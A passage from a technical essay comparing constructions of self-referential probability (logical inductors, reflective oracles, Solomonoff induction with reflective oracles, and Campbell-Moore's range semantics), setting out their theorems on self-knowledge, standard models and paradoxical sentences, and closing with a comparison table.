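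We can also estimate how close the price has to be to 0.8. Suppose a trader buys one share at 0.79 or below, sells one at 0.81 or above, and trades proportionally less in between. If the price is a small amount d below 0.8, the trader buys 100d shares and gains at least 20 cents on each, for a total of at least 20d dollars. It gains more if the price is d above 0.8. If the theorem-lister settled every χₙ by the next day, the differences from 0.8 would therefore have to add up to a finite total. The general theorem gives no such rate, and Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their convergence bounds are poor.

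Each χₙ is either true or false, depending on whether the price falls just below 0.8. The proportion of true sentences among χ₁ to χₙ comes arbitrarily close to 80% again and again, and no efficient trader can pick out the days on which a bet would pay. We stipulated a pattern like this in the toy sequence for W, but here the traders enforce it.

An ordinary error therefore replaces the infinitesimal. On any given day, the price differs from 0.8 by a rational number, possibly 0, that shrinks as the days pass.

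The counterpart of G is also no longer a problem. Let gₙ be equivalent to Pₙ(gₙ) < 1. The price of gₙ tends to 1, by the argument about buying, but it can be exactly 1 on only finitely many days. Consider a trader that sells one share of gₙ at a price of 1, and proportionally less at lower prices, down to nothing at 1 − 1/2ⁿ. If the price is below 1, gₙ is true and the trader loses at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, so its total losses never exceed $1. If the price is exactly 1, gₙ is false and the trader gains a dollar. This trader would exploit any market that set the price at 1 infinitely often. So from some day on, every gₙ is true and a price close to 1 is accurate, whereas ℙ gives probability 1 to a G that is false.

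### What a logical inductor knows about itself

The self-knowledge theorem concerns sequences of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a program can write out efficiently. Choose rational numbers a and b (they may also vary from day to day) and positive margins δₙ that an efficient program can compute and that tend to 0. Then there are positive errors εₙ, also tending to 0, such that on every day n:

- if ℙₙ(φₙ) lies between a + δₙ and b − δₙ, the price of "a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b" is above 1 − εₙ;
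- if ℙₙ(φₙ) lies at or below a − δₙ, or at or above b + δₙ, the price of that statement is below εₙ.

This is approximate reflection, with a margin at each end of the interval and near-certainty in place of certainty. The theorem does not apply within δₙ of an endpoint, so χₙ does not contradict it.

The errors εₙ depend on the sequence, so the theorem gives no guarantee about a particular sentence on a particular day. No single ε could work for all sentences, because on any day the market has a finite price list and every sentence not on the list has price 0. Infinitely many true statements about that day's prices therefore have price 0 on that day, so the general bound that ℙ could not be certain of is false for a logical inductor.

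Logical inductors also satisfy a version of van Fraassen's principle about later probabilities. Roughly, a logical inductor gives φ a probability of at least p, conditional on the price of φ being above p on a chosen later day. The condition has to be blurred, so that a price only slightly above p counts only partly. With a sharp condition, the principle would fail when φ is the sentence "the price of φ on that day will be below 0.5". If the price is exactly 0.5, φ is false, and the inductor gives it a very low probability conditional on that price. But the inductor gives φ a probability of roughly 0.5 when the condition is only that the price is extremely close to 0.5.

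### The limiting prices

The price of each sentence converges, and the limits form a coherent assignment, ℙ∞. Arithmetic can also define ℙ∞, so there is a sentence W∞ equivalent to "the limiting price of W∞ is below 0.3". The result for χₙ does not carry over to W∞.

PA neither proves nor refutes W∞, because it proves nothing false about the ordinary numbers. If PA proved W∞, the limiting price would be 1 and W∞ would be false. If PA refuted W∞, the limiting price would be 0 and W∞ would be true. A share in W∞ therefore never pays out, so nobody can make a sure profit from a wrong price. This argument does not rule out a limit of 0.6, in which case W∞ would be false but have probability 0.6.

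Approximate reflection must fail for ℙ∞. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that ℙ∞ assigns probability 1 to a sentence only if the theory proves it. If approximate reflection held, PA would then prove all the correct interval statements, and ℙ∞ would be computable. But we have already ruled out computable coherent assignments over PA.

ℙ∞ assigns probability 1 to exactly the theorems of PA. These are all true of the standard numbers, so ℙ∞ never assigns probability 1 to a false sentence about itself, but it also assigns many true sentences a probability below 1.

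ℙ∞ does not get rid of nonstandard models either. It gives positive probability to "PA is inconsistent", because the theorem-lister never produces evidence against nonstandard numbers. Numeral additivity therefore fails for this sentence. Mercier and colleagues show that some such failure is unavoidable. Over PA, an assignment that satisfies numeral additivity must match arithmetical truth exactly, so it cannot be defined in arithmetic.

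The complete theory of the standard numbers has probability 0 under ℙ∞. Suppose it had probability c > 0. By countable additivity, some conjunction of finitely many truths is a true sentence θ with probability below 1.5c. If φ is true, θ ∧ φ has probability at least c. If φ is false, θ ∧ φ has probability below 0.5c. Comparing ℙ∞(θ ∧ φ) with a rational number between 0.5c and c would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, contradicting Tarski's theorem.

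ℙ∞ excludes the standard models because a program can approximate it. This argument uses no liar-like sentence, unlike the one for ℙ, which depends on G. The 2013 construction can at least take true arithmetic as its base theory, and then it assigns the right probability to every sentence that doesn't contain P. A logical inductor can't use true arithmetic, because a program must be able to list the theorems of its base theory.

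The loss is small for predictions with a deadline. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability assigned on day n to "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1. The remaining doubt about PA's consistency concerns only proofs longer than any bound we can compute.

### Programs that consult a reflective oracle

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, keep the probabilities fixed and narrow the questions instead. They consider programs that can toss coins and consult an oracle, an outside source of answers. A query consists of a program M and a rational number p, and asks whether M returns 1 with probability above p. M may consult the same oracle, even about itself. For programs that are certain to stop and return 0 or 1, a reflective oracle obeys these rules:

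- it answers 1 if M returns 1 with probability above p;
- it answers 0 if M returns 1 with probability below p;
- it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, which plays the role of the diagonal lemma here, lets a program contain a description of its own code. So let M query the oracle on whether M returns 1 with probability above 0.3, and then return the opposite of the answer. If the probability were above 0.3, the oracle would always answer 1 and M would always return 0. If it were below 0.3, the oracle would always answer 0 and M would always return 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability is exactly 0.3, and the oracle must answer 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest. The 30% is now the frequency of a random outcome, whereas for W it was a share of models.

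With a threshold of 1/2, the oracle has to return each answer with probability 1/2. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, note that every reflective oracle answers this program the same way.

Setting the threshold to 1 gives the counterpart of G. M must return 1 with probability 1, so the oracle must always answer 0. This answer is correct because the oracle may answer 0 when the probability equals the threshold, so 0 means only that the probability is at most 1. As a result, the answers don't reliably distinguish a probability of exactly 1 from a smaller one. Wyeth and colleagues show that a program can approximate any such probability to arbitrary precision by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, but it may not be able to find the exact value.

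The proof that reflective oracles exist uses the same infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem as the 2013 proof, and it gives no way to approximate the oracle. Researchers later found a reflective oracle whose answer probabilities a program can approximate in the limit, and Wyeth and colleagues extended this result to programs with more than two possible outputs.

Reflective oracles were originally developed for game theory. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails; one wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices is consistent. Simulation doesn't help, since each program would simulate the other simulating it, forever. With a reflective oracle, each program can query which choice has the higher expected payoff. The oracle's random answers make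 both players choose heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

None of this involves nonstandard numbers, because it all concerns what programs do in ordinary finite runs. But many sentences of arithmetic are not about finite runs. One example is "every n has F", where a program can check F for each number. We could write a program that searches for a number without F and returns 1 if it finds one, but if every n has F, the search never ends. Fallenstein and colleagues extend the rules to any program M that may never halt by letting the oracle answer as if M returned 1 with some probability q, which must lie between the probability that M returns 1 and the probability that M does not return 0. For an endless search, q can be anything from 0 to 1. The oracle may therefore answer exactly as it would if a counterexample existed, so we can't tell from its answers whether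 the sentence is true.

That freedom also brings back the procrastination paradox. If no agent ever presses the button, the search for a later agent who does never ends, and the oracle may answer that the search will succeed.

### A predictor inside its own class

Recent work has strengthened the self-knowledge that reflective oracles provide, without widening the range of questions they can answer. Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit of a sequence by combining many hypotheses and giving simpler ones more weight. Normally the combined predictor is harder to compute than the hypotheses it combines. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that an oracle with deterministic answers doesn't solve this problem. A stronger oracle makes the old predictor computable, but it also enlarges the class of hypotheses, and the best predictor for the enlarged class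 can't be computed even with that oracle, a regress that resembles Tarski's hierarchy of languages.

A reflective oracle removes the need for ever stronger predictors. Kusum works with a predictor that belongs to its own class of hypotheses and also dominates that class. Dominance means that for each hypothesis there is a positive constant such that the predictor gives every finite bit string at least that constant times the probability the hypothesis gives it. Kusum also constructs a predictor whose class contains exactly the hypotheses computable from the predictor's own predictions.

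This kind of self-reference can help a predictor learn a rule that governs only some of the bits. Suppose that every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn the rule for the even bits. Kusum compares the reflective predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts on odd bits. Each is scored by the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual bits, so their scores can differ only on the even bits. Because the predictor dominates this hypothesis, the total difference has a finite bound. The predictor's probability for the correct even bit therefore tends to 1.

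### Ranges instead of single values

Campbell-Moore's semantics covers quantified sentences and builds in the standard numbers. It starts from a collection of possible worlds. Each world contains exactly the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, settles the facts that don't involve truth or probability, and has its own probability measure over the worlds. The evaluation of sentences follows Saul Kripke's theory of truth from 1975. At first every sentence is open at every world. Then, stage by stage, sentences come to hold or fail:

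- a sentence without truth or probability holds or fails according to the world's facts;
- "φ is true" holds once φ holds, and fails once φ fails;
- "φ has probability at least a" holds at a world once that world's measure gives at least a to the worlds where φ holds;
- the same claim fails once the measure gives more than 1 − a to the worlds where φ fails.

Suppose a world gives weight 1/3 to each of three worlds, and φ holds at one, fails at another and is undecided at the third. Then, at the first world, "φ has probability at least 0.3" holds, "φ has probability at least 0.7" fails, and "φ has probability at least 0.5" is undecided. The probability of φ there is the range from 1/3 to 2/3. Once a sentence holds or fails at a world, later stages never reverse that, so the process eventually stops changing anything.

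Now let π be equivalent to "π does not have probability at least 1/2". The process can settle π at a world only if it has already settled π at others. It starts with π unsettled everywhere, so π stays unsettled and its range is 0 to 1. W and G both get this uninformative range. The omega-inconsistency never arises, but the process also no longer gives the informative answer 0.3 for W.

The liar sentence λ, "λ is not true", is open too. A disjunction holds only if one of its parts does, so "λ or not λ" is also open. The lower end of its range is 0, even though it is a logical truth, and the upper end of the range for the contradiction "λ and not λ" is 1. By contrast, "0 = 0 or λ" has probability exactly 1, because 0 = 0 holds. Supervaluation, a different treatment of open sentences, could make "λ or not λ" hold, but the verdict on a disjunction would no longer depend only on the verdicts on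 its parts. Campbell-Moore prefers to keep that dependence.

Her final models are nevertheless classical. When the process ends, she counts as false every claim still open that a sentence is true or has at least a given probability. "λ or not λ" is then true in the model, although the model's truth predicate does not apply to it. π's lower probability is 0, so π does not have probability at least 1/2 in the final model. This makes π true there, although "π is true" is also false.

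Introspection relies on this split. The usual principle fails at π. Campbell-Moore's version avoids this failure because it applies only when "π does not have probability at least 1/2" falls under the truth predicate, and that sentence does not. For claims that do fall under the predicate, introspection holds without any margin of error if each world's measure is certain of itself.

A form of numeral additivity still holds. If the measures are countably additive, the lower end of the range for "some number has F" is the limit, as n grows, of the lower ends for "some number from 0 to n has F", and likewise for the upper ends. But Campbell-Moore needs the ω-rule, which has infinitely many premises, to capture the semantics completely in an axiomatic theory. Ordinary finite proofs can't single out the standard numbers here, just as they can't in PA.

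### The constructions side by side

| | 2013 construction | Logical induction | Reflective oracles | Campbell-Moore's semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | Probability 0 | Satisfies all limiting certainties, but has limiting probability 0 | Ordinary finite runs; no models needed | Built into every world |
| Classical logic | Yes | In the limit; daily prices may be incoherent | Not a logic of sentences | In the final models, but not under the truth predicate |
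| Precise values | Yes | Yes, but they change daily | Yes; partly arbitrary for programs that may never stop | Only a range for some sentences |
| Self-knowledge | Certain of every open interval around a value | Daily prices, with errors that tend to 0; approximate reflection fails for the limit | Any precision, but not always the exact value; a predictor can belong to its own class | Exact for claims under the truth predicate, if each world is certain of its own measure |
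| Sentences covered | All | All, but the self-knowledge theorem concerns daily prices | Claims about program outputs | All, though some stay open |
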